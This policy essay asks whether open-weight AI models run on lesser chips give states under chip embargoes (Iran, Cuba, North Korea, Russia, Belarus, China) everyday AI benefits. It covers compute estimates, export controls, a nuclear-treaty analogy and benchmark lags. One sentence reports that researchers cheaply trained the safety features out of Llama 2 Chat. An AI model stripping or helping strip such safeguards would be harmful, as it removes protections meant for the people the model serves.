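# Open-weight AI models on domestic hardware as a source of everyday AI for states denied advanced chips

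## Open weights, inference and the states that are refused advanced chips

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Such models are of particular interest to countries that cannot buy advanced AI chips because the United States or other suppliers refuse to sell to them. These countries will struggle to build leading AI systems of their own, but they can download a model built elsewhere and run it on whatever lesser chips they own to translate documents, tutor pupils, advise nurses or write software.

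People who argue about chip controls draw two different lessons from this, that the controls do little harm to ordinary life and that they achieve little. Both lessons start from the fact that building a model takes vastly more computation than using it.

### Weights, tokens, training and inference

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines these as what determines a model's output in response to an input. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each a word or part of one; a thousand tokens of English make about 750 words. The model multiplies and adds using the weights and the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

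Training produces the weights, which start as random numbers. The training program feeds the model real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then use worked examples and rewards for good answers to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant, in a shorter stage called post-training.

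Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. It does not change the model's weights, so a downloaded copy does not learn from its users. The copy has no information more recent than its training text unless someone supplies newer documents with the question.

Training and inference also make different demands on hardware. In training, every adjustment to the weights draws on results from all the chips, so thousands of them have to exchange data constantly for weeks or months. Some hardware always fails at that scale, and *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how developers build in redundancy so that a local fault does not wreck a run costing millions of dollars. Inference is much easier to divide. A machine or small cluster that holds one copy of the model can answer questions without being connected to any other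 copy. Some chips can therefore be called inference-grade, meaning that they are good enough to run finished models but poorly suited, alone or in the numbers a country is allowed, to training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date).

### How much computation each job takes

Engineers estimate the computation with two rules of thumb:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens.
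- Running takes about 2 × parameters for each token.

These figures count arithmetic operations. Running a model takes 2 operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training includes the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6.

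A real model gives the numbers some life. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model named V4-Pro in 2026. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it applies 49 billion parameters to each token. With an illustrative 30 trillion training tokens:

- Training: 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × (49 × 10⁹) × 1,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ operations.

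The training run therefore takes as much computation as 90 billion answers, or a thousand answers for each person in a country of 90 million. The ratio is three times the number of training tokens divided by the length of an answer in tokens. The size of the model doesn't affect it, because it appears in both formulas and cancels out.

These figures are rough and err in both directions. DeepSeek actually used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, which brings the training figure close to 10²⁵, and the formula ignores post-training and earlier experiments. Running the model also involves processing the question, and models that reason step by step may produce tens of thousands of tokens before they reach a conclusion. An answer a hundred times longer cuts the 90 billion to 900 million. The rule for running also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to those before it,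 which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. DeepSeek designed V4 largely around that problem. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that the company's previous model did.

Even after all of these corrections, a single answer takes much less computation than training the model. The same may not be true of a whole population asking questions all day, because a developer pays for training once, while the total cost of inference grows with use.

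V4-Pro was not a very large training run. In Luong's figures for 2025, Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about fifty times more than V4-Pro, and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 1.5 × 10²⁵. A shortage of advanced chips hinders runs of this size most.

Adapting a finished model takes much less computation than training one. Suppose a ministry had a billion tokens of text in a local language and wanted to make V4-Pro better at that language. By the training formula, this would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or one thirty-thousandth of the original run, although it would need considerably more memory than running the model.

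### Fitting a large model onto modest hardware

Chips must hold a model's weights in memory as well as perform the computation, and memory is often the greater difficulty. Two techniques, mixture-of-experts and quantisation, largely determine which models fit on which machines.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each token. Many of its layers contain small sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing step scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3%, and the smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the popularity of this design in China to the chip controls, since developers who are short of computing power have good reason to use less of it. An excluded state that downloads such a model also needs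 less computing power to run it.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces computation but not the memory required. The model may use any of the experts for the next token, so all 1.6 trillion parameters have to be kept in memory that can be read quickly.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight in fewer bits, in effect rounding it. A model of 1.6 trillion parameters fills 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common format, and 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits, which is still several chips' worth. A model the size of V4-Flash takes about 140 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding this coarse can make a model less accurate, so DeepSeek introduced the 4-bit rounding of the experts' weights in the later stages of training, which lets the model adjust to it. The 4-bit weights save memory, but *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing hardware does the arithmetic no faster with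 them than with 8-bit weights.

### What the user holds and what the provider can withdraw

Whether a country can count on a model depends less on how good the model is than on where the weights are.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and the user has only an account. The provider can see the questions, change the price, swap the model for another or close the account, and a government can make it do so. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to block non-Americans, including those in allied countries, from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reports that the company took both models offline for everyone because screening every user was so complicated. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6.

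With an open-weight model, the user holds a copy of the weights. The developer can take down the download page, stop issuing improved versions or attach stricter terms to the next release, but neither it nor a government that later regrets the publication can withdraw the copies already on other people's machines. Meinhardt and colleagues note that nobody has a full picture of where open models are in use, because anyone with adequate hardware can run them without telling anybody. Download counts give a rough indication of how widely the models are used.

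The same model can be used as a hosted service or run locally. Someone who uses DeepSeek through the company's own app is using a hosted service, with all the exposure that brings, even though the model's weights are public. Security comes from having both the weights and the hardware to run them on.

Developers of fully open-source models, which are rare, also publish the training data and code. Luong warns that most models described as "open" are only open-weight, and newspapers often use "open-source" for both. The data and code help researchers who want to study how a model was made or to rebuild it. They are less useful to a state without advanced chips, because rebuilding a large model means repeating the 10²⁵ operations used to train it.

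### Which states are excluded, and why

An excluded state is one that suppliers of advanced AI chips refuse to serve, whether through an embargo, an export control or an agreement among themselves. In late 2026 the excluded states were Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Russia, Belarus and China. They have little else in common, and their differences affect how useful a downloaded model is likely to be to each.

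Embargoes that have nothing to do with AI cover AI chips bound for Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export to Cuba anything on its control list and most goods that are not on it, and its general policy is to refuse. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers a comprehensive embargo on Iran. The BIS rules have a separate section for North Korea, which is also under a United Nations arms embargo. Restrictions this broad hinder imports of ordinary office servers as well as clusters of AI chips, so they also make it harder to run models on domestic hardware.

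Russia and Belarus are under wartime controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Commerce Department imposed new licence requirements on product categories ranging from electronics and computers to aircraft parts, including some microelectronics that Russia could previously buy without a licence. The stated purpose was to deprive Russia of things it cannot make itself. Part of the invasion force set out from Belarus, which got many of the same restrictions. Both countries had therefore been buying lawfully for years before the controls began. The requirements were still in force in July 2026, when eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus* listed them in the current federal code. Belarus may be the first to have its controls lifted. In September 2026 Washington lifted some sanctions on it as Minsk freed 25 more prisoners, and an American envoy, John Coale, held out the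 prospect of further relief, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Belarus releases over two dozen prisoners as US sanctions lifted*.

China's case is different. The United States trades with China on an enormous scale and aims its controls narrowly at the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. The first of these controls came in October 2022, and the United States has changed the threshold for restricted chips several times since. Luong describes their main target as chips for training frontier models. China also makes its own AI chips, and it is the main source of the models that other excluded states would download. Of the 25 highest-scoring open-weight models that Meinhardt and colleagues listed from a public leaderboard in December 2025, 23 were Chinese.

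Syria used to be grouped with Iran, Cuba and North Korea, and the BIS rules, in a text last amended in September 2025, still name it alongside Cuba and Iran, but that grouping is out of date. According to OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), the president ended the comprehensive sanctions in June 2025, and the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for mainly civilian goods that September. On 24 August 2026 the State Department removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism after 47 years, leaving Iran, Cuba and North Korea (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*). Some export controls remain. The law firm Steptoe cautioned in *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* that changes to the export regulations were still to come, and OFAC explains that officials judge applications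 case by case for the remaining controlled goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips would presumably fall in that group. Syria is therefore not an excluded state in the sense used here, because its buyers can apply for licences and may well succeed, though nobody seems yet to have tested this with a large order of AI chips.

The list of states denied advanced chips could also grow. A supplier club is an agreement among the few countries that make these chips, and the machines for producing them, to sell only to buyers who accept common conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does something similar for nuclear materials and equipment. A supplier club could exclude a state for declining the conditions, even if that state had not invaded another country or come under an embargo.

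Defenders of a club of this kind, or of the present controls, can argue that an excluded population keeps the everyday uses of AI and that its government loses only the means to train frontier models. Critics can reply that a government which gets capable AI anyway has not lost much, and that suppliers are giving up sales and goodwill for very little. Better downloaded models make both the case for denying chips and the case for ending the denial look stronger. How far, then, do open-weight models on domestic hardware meet a country's everyday needs, and does that make refusing it advanced chips easier to justify, or hardly worth the trouble?

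## The argument that denial is narrow because open-weight models remain available

Someone who wants to show that chip denial leaves everyday life alone needs five premises:

1. The restriction withholds only the hardware for training frontier models.
2. Ordinary benefits come from running models, not from training frontier ones.
3. Published models are good enough for those benefits.
4. Excluded states can get enough chips to run the models.
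5. Excluded states can obtain the weights, and can go on obtaining new ones.

If all five are true, people in an excluded state keep the ordinary civilian benefits of AI in daily work, education, health, public services and business. Their government loses only the computing power to train frontier models, and in that sense the denial is narrow.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only about one third. But most of them can be partly true. If a country had enough chips for its hospitals but too few for its schools, the argument would still hold for the hospitals.

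### What would defeat each premise

It is difficult to write a rule that withholds only training hardware, because the chips that train frontier models also run them. The difference lies mostly in how many chips one owner has. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Real training runs reach perhaps 30% of that, the figure that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use in a cost estimate. At that rate:

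- 1,000 A100s would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's.
- 10,000 A100s would need four months for the same run.
- 10,000 A100s would need about 17 years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

A supplier could therefore let a country have several thousand older chips for its hospitals and offices without giving it the means to train at the frontier. The safe number would change as chips get faster and training methods improve, but a government that wanted its denial to be narrow would have some room to be generous. Licensing records that showed officials refusing forty chips to a hospital would be strong evidence against the premise that denial is narrow. The premise fits the controls on China better than it fits the embargoes on Iran, Cuba and North Korea, where it fails because ordinary servers are covered too.

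A critic of the claim that ordinary benefits come from running models would have to find benefits that a country gets only by training frontier models itself. Adapting a model to a local language doesn't qualify, because it takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training. Wages and profits from a domestic AI industry might qualify, as might scientific work that needs a very large cluster. Whether these benefits count as "ordinary" depends partly on how the word is defined, and defenders of denial should state which benefits their definition excludes.

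Trials with real users would be the best test of whether open-weight models are good enough. The models have to meet the needs of a nurse, pupil or programmer, so a closed model's lead in advanced mathematics would be weak evidence against them. If an open-weight model regularly got drug doses wrong in Persian, that would be a serious failing, even if its average score across many languages was good.

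Testing the premise about chips for running models requires knowing how many chips have arrived, what buyers paid, and how the number of questions the chips can answer in a day compares with the number people want to ask. Smuggled chips would help make this premise true, but they have no bearing on whether the restriction itself is narrow.

The supply of weights could fail if developers switched to hosted models, wrote licences that shut out users in certain countries, or published so late that the release lag (the time between a capability first appearing in a closed frontier model and its appearing in an open-weight one) grew from months into years. One blocked download page would not show that supply had failed, because other people would still have copies to pass on.

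### Who argues that ordinary use can be spared

Three texts from 2024 argue that governments can restrict frontier computing power while leaving most AI alone, but none relies on open weights to make that argument.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI chips out of any controls. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules aimed at these chips would leave nearly all computing untouched. That share is a misleading measure of what people might miss, because these few chips matter a great deal to anyone who uses AI. They acknowledge in the same paper that deploying AI on a large scale often takes thousands of specialised chips.

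The paper treats the benefits separately. "Negative redistribution" makes it harder for rivals, or for countries that fail to regulate AI, to acquire computing power. "Positive redistribution" makes it easier for poorer countries, through help with building data centres, facilities shared by several states, or a reserved portion of existing capacity at a subsidised price. Sastry and colleagues admit that the two can conflict, because a supplier that sends chips only to states capable of preventing misuse will mostly turn away poor ones. They discuss published weights as a threat, because publication lets someone with moderate technical skill skip training, the stage that the controls exist to restrict. In the narrow-denial argument, the same fact is a benefit, because states denied chips can also skip training.

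Heim and Koessler write about regulating AI developers, not about denying chips to countries, and mention published weights only in passing. They want regulators to use training computation as an "initial filter", looking closely at the few models above a threshold and leaving the rest alone. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order then in force set one of 10²⁶.

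This is a useful precedent for drawing a line at the frontier, but it gives little support for denial. Heim and Koessler regard training computation as a crude proxy for risk. They think crossing the threshold should normally lead to reporting and testing, and that further restrictions should depend on the results. They would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Denying a country advanced chips is a much heavier measure than asking a company for a report, and no country can get the denial lifted by passing a safety test.

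*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for a supplier club. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. The plan covers models narrowly, leaving out those without dangerous capabilities, but its hardware restrictions are broader because a state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and software.

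*Chips for Peace* reserves benefits for members, who might receive subsidised access to frontier models, help tailoring them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe never mentions open-weight release as a way to deliver these benefits, and it would fit the plan badly. The paper warns that a state might collect chips and weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, so the benefits have to survive a member's defection without strengthening the defector. Nobody can take back published weights, and non-members would also get them free, which would make joining less attractive.

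The Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule" in its last days. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as dividing the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, most other countries faced some, and states under arms embargoes were already unable to buy American chips. The rule also regulated where companies could store the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025.

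That July the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended tightening export controls while helping other countries get useful AI applications, so that they would need less frontier computing of their own. This comes close to basing policy on the premise that ordinary benefits come from using models. But CNAS meant prospective partners, such as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Something like a club of partners has since begun to form. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

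Any benefits these proposals offer go to members, partners or poor countries, usually in a form the giver can ration. The proposals offer nothing specifically for countries under embargo. The open-weights argument is that those countries can instead use models that somebody else publishes.

### The nuclear bargain

Diplomats have tried for more than half a century to withhold nuclear weapons without withholding nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised never to acquire the weapons. In return, Article IV (in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

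Some peaceful nuclear equipment is also useful for making bombs. Enriching uranium a little makes reactor fuel, and enriching it much further makes bomb material. Reprocessing recovers plutonium from spent fuel, which can also be used in a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore limits sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and its limits have become stricter. In the guidelines published as IAEA (2003), the group asked suppliers to "exercise restraint". Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), suppliers should refuse any buyer that does not meet six conditions, including full compliance with the treaty and effective export controls. Even a buyer that qualifies should get an enrichment plant only on terms that prevent it from copying the technology, and should promise never to enrich uranium beyond 20%.

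The same guidelines ask suppliers to make it easier for other countries to obtain nuclear material for peaceful use, so a country without its own enrichment plant can still buy fuel and generate electricity. Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium. On that comparison, a published model is something like reactor fuel, a finished product that a country can use without being able to make it.

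Many of the countries subject to the nuclear version are unhappy with it. Speaking for the non-aligned parties at the treaty's review conference on 4 May 2026, Indonesia complained of "undue restrictions" and of export control regimes that exclude developing countries. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) also claims a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle, including enrichment, and urges caution over schemes to assure fuel supplies, such as an international fuel bank. In a statement to another committee the same day, Indonesia said that limits on sales to countries that accept full inspections were contrary to the treaty's "letter and spirit" (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). Iran, which is also excluded from AI chip sales, had submitted its own paper on the right to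 peaceful nuclear energy, listed among Reaching Critical Will's *working papers*.

Suppliers disagree. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* presents the guidelines, which suppliers first agreed in 1977, as a way to meet the duty to cooperate without helping anyone build a bomb. American officials dismissed some complaints as "spurious" in a statement to a treaty conference, which New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* reproduces, and stressed that Article IV covers only peaceful activities that conform with the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without substantive agreement, RRI's *Indonesia Urges Nuclear Disarmament After NPT Deadlock* (2026) reports.

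The complaints have persisted even though nuclear fuel is sold commercially. An excluded government may likewise regard a foreign model, however good, as a poor substitute for being able to train its own. This suggests that supplying the everyday uses of AI would not settle the political quarrel, though it doesn't show that patients or pupils are worse off.

### Where the comparison fails

A reactor needs fuel to generate power, so its operator has to keep buying more, and a supplier can refuse each time. Model weights are not used up. A country that has downloaded V4-Flash once can copy it to every hospital for the price of the disks and keep using it even if DeepSeek stops offering it. In this respect, published weights are more secure than anything Article IV gives the owner of a reactor. They do go out of date, but an ageing model can still translate documents.

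Chips break and become outdated, so a country that cannot make them has to keep buying them. They are also what the denying state withholds.

Another difference is that no one can make inspection a condition of copying a model. Nuclear suppliers are supposed to sell only to states that promise not to build explosives and that accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Anyone can download an open-weight model without promising anything, and can then alter it. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers with $200 and a single graphics chip trained the safety features out of Llama 2 Chat, a model from the American company Meta. The paper finds no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing weights. A published model is ready to run, but knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one.

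It is also easier to separate peaceful from dangerous uses of uranium than of chips. The level of enrichment limits what uranium can be used for, so suppliers can set a ceiling of 20%. O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country can still buy reactor fuel if it can't buy centrifuges, but it may have nothing to run its downloaded models on without AI chips.

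Finally, under the treaty, states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise of help with peaceful uses. Nobody has made the six excluded states a comparable promise about AI.

### Who gets the credit

Even if all five premises were true, it would be odd for American officials to claim credit for sparing Iranian patients if the model advising those patients' nurses came from a Chinese company whose access to chips Washington was trying to limit.

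The same amount of insulin could reach a city under two different embargoes. In the first, the government imposing the embargo exempts medicine. It issues licences, tells banks they may handle the payments, and accepts some risk that traders will abuse the exemption. If deliveries stop, the city's hospitals can appeal to the exemption. In the second, the government bans insulin along with everything else, and smugglers bring it in. The patients may be equally well today, but the second government has done nothing for them, and if its customs officers get better at stopping smugglers, people will die.

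Open weights fit neither case exactly, because a developer that openly publishes a model isn't smuggling it, and a government that leaves downloads alone isn't trying to block the relief. A closer comparison would be a neighbouring country that gives insulin away without the embargoing government trying to stop it. Nuclear power provides precedents for help from a rival. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recalls that American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries. When one side refused a country and the other supplied it, the country got its electricity, but hardly thanks to the side that refused.

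Help from third parties still matters when a government weighs the effects of its policy. A bus company that drops a route does less harm if a competitor serves the same road, and it can reasonably consider that when making the decision. But it can't claim to provide the competitor's service, and it should reconsider if the competitor goes bankrupt.

People who defend chip denial as narrow can mean that the harm is small, that the denier intends it to be small, or that the denier guarantees that it will be.

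The harm to ordinary users depends only on what they end up with. Published weights count in full, whoever made them, and smuggled chips count too, although smuggling raises prices and makes supplies unreliable. Even under an embargo that is broad on paper, the harm could be small if enough chips leaked through.

A state's actions show whether it intends its denial of chips to be narrow, such as whether it exempts small orders, allows sales of older chips, and changes its rules when clinics go without. The existence of open-weight models is evidence of that intention only if officials took them into account when deciding what to withhold. Attempts to cut people off from finished models would suggest that the state intends a broader denial. The American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models is a worrying sign, though a defender can fairly reply that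 it applied only to frontier models, not ordinary ones.

A guarantee requires much more, because somebody has to be responsible for making up the shortfall if the publishers stop releasing models. The medicine exemption shows that a government can make such a promise even to people in a country it is punishing. For AI, the equivalent might be a standing licence for a fixed number of inference-grade chips and a commitment to keep suitable weights available. Until a government that denies chips offers something like this, its defenders can say at most that the harm happens to be small, and they have to keep checking that it still is.

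American officials would have particular trouble basing a guarantee of continued access on today's publishers, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the controls on China are meant to restrict what their developers can train. The better those controls work, the fewer capable models Iran and Cuba will probably be able to download.

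## What published models can do for everyday needs

The argument that chip denial is narrow depends on published models being good enough for ordinary life. That standard can be absolute, met if a country's clinics, schools, offices and programmers get useful help from the models they can run, or relative, met only if the country does not fall steadily behind competitors with better models.

Suppose a company in Minsk writes software for foreign clients. A job takes its engineers 100 hours without AI and 60 with a downloaded model, while a rival in Warsaw with a better hosted model needs 40. The Minsk company saves 40 hours on every job, so the model passes the absolute test. But if both companies pay the same wages, the rival can charge a third less and the Minsk company may lose the contract, so the model fails the relative test. If the engineers instead used it to write a booking system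 for a local hospital, with no foreign company bidding, the hospital would still get its software sooner.

A country that is always six months behind does not necessarily lose ground steadily. If better models halved the hours needed for a job every year, a company with a constant six-month lag would always need about 1.4 times as many hours as its rival (the square root of 2). The handicap would grow if the lag lengthened, or if the rival's early contracts brought it customers and experience that a later model could not make up for. Patients mostly have reason to care about how well the models available to them work, and finance ministers about how those models compare with rivals' models.

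### The models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, estimates each model's general ability with a score called the Progress Index. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models*, as it stood in November 2026, the first twelve entries are all Chinese. They include:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Progress Index |
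|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 318 |

The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 341 does not mean that a model is 7% better than one with 318. Size makes notably little difference to the score. Alibaba's Flash-Next scores slightly higher than a model from the same company with thirteen times as many parameters. For a country short of chips, that result is more encouraging than any of the scores at the top of the table.

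Most of the licences are permissive. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps dated notes on new models, records that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, under the MIT licence and that Alibaba released the small Qwen 3.8 27B under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow commercial use and modification with very few conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, which requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. This requirement might affect a national cloud company serving every hospital, but not a hospital running K3 for its own staff.

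American developers have published less. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which Artificial Analysis called the most intelligent American open-weight model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was behind DeepSeek and Qwen models of the time, but it could run on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. By April 2026 the strongest open-weight models from outside China were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that American developers offer no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance.

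That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, ranks fourth in Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models of all sizes. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen4 35B lead Artificial Analysis' comparison of small models (4 to 40 billion parameters).

Europe's contribution is smaller. The French company Mistral has published weights since 2023, and in December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, under an Apache 2.0 licence. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, also under Apache 2.0, in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Apertus is weaker at reasoning than the leading Chinese models, but its developers trained it on text in more than a thousand languages and documented the data, so a ministry can check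 how much of the training text is in its own language.

### How far behind the best closed models

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the release lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026. It compared models using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates.

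The word "significantly" makes this a lenient test. Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch previously estimated a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

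The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to be only two months behind.

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

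p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. After rescaling, every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task where V4-Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A lag of eight months therefore makes a large difference to anyone who needs the task done.

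GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, reached a result similar to CAISI's. This is a useful check because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so a sceptic might suspect it of underrating Chinese models. The analysis put open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks whose questions are private and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later single-subject results in the same range. The gap was about seven months in September for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in October for cybersecurity.

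The gap also changes with each release. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Willison noted that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. A month later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A fair estimate of the gap in 2026 is four to eight months, with six to eight months the better estimate for difficult work.

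Small models lag more, though less than one might expect. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models have improved a great deal since then. A year later Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison considers an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below both GLM-5.2 and the August update of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters.

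### Why practical work can show a wider gap

A model can do better on a benchmark than on the work the benchmark represents. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them harder towards public benchmarks, which would explain why the same models do worse on private ones. CAISI's two programming tests illustrate this. In SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, models fix reported faults in well-known software. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, models rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

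Tuning probably does not explain all of that difference. PortBench is also harder, and a hard test separates models that score close together near the top of an easier one. Either way, someone who looked only at the public test would badly underestimate what GPT-5.5 adds.

Developers also report scores at the highest reasoning setting, where a model writes out long working before it answers. The commentary *On Kimi K3* objects that all of K3's published scores use this setting, and suggests that the model is about six months behind overall. A country with few chips may not have the computing power to generate so many tokens per question. Using a lower setting need not reduce performance much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drops only from 324 to 319 on the Progress Index when Artificial Analysis lowers the setting by one level. Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B "defaults to wildly overthinking things",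 so some of the working is unnecessary.

Somebody also has to run the model properly. CAISI ran its tests on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which an excluded state cannot lawfully buy, and followed the developers' recommended settings. Without a special prompt from Z.ai, scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) found so much variation among companies hosting the same open-weight model that in August 2026 it launched an index of the differences. A hospital's IT department could easily do worse than a commercial host without noticing.

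Epoch adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, which would make the true gap even wider. This matters for a military or scientific comparison, but much less for the company in Minsk, because its rival in Warsaw cannot buy an unreleased model either.

All of this concerns difficult work. On easy tasks, the lag in months can overstate the loss, because a better model adds little once an older one does the task reliably.

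### Translation and tutoring

School mathematics is one of those tasks. CAISI tested models on three sets of advanced, competition-style secondary-school problems. GLM-5.2 solved 96% to 99% of each set and GPT-5.5 solved 96% to 100%, a difference that a pupil checking homework would not notice.

A model that can solve problems may not teach well, and the better evidence on teaching comes from trials with older, closed models. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria where pupils used GPT-4 under a teacher's guidance. The pupils gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group had no after-school programme, so some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons rather than the model.

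Published models overtook GPT-4 long ago. GPT-4's two 2023 versions score 122 and 126 on Epoch's index, while Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scores 150. If GPT-4 was good enough to help those pupils, a published model should be capable enough to do the same, at least in English.

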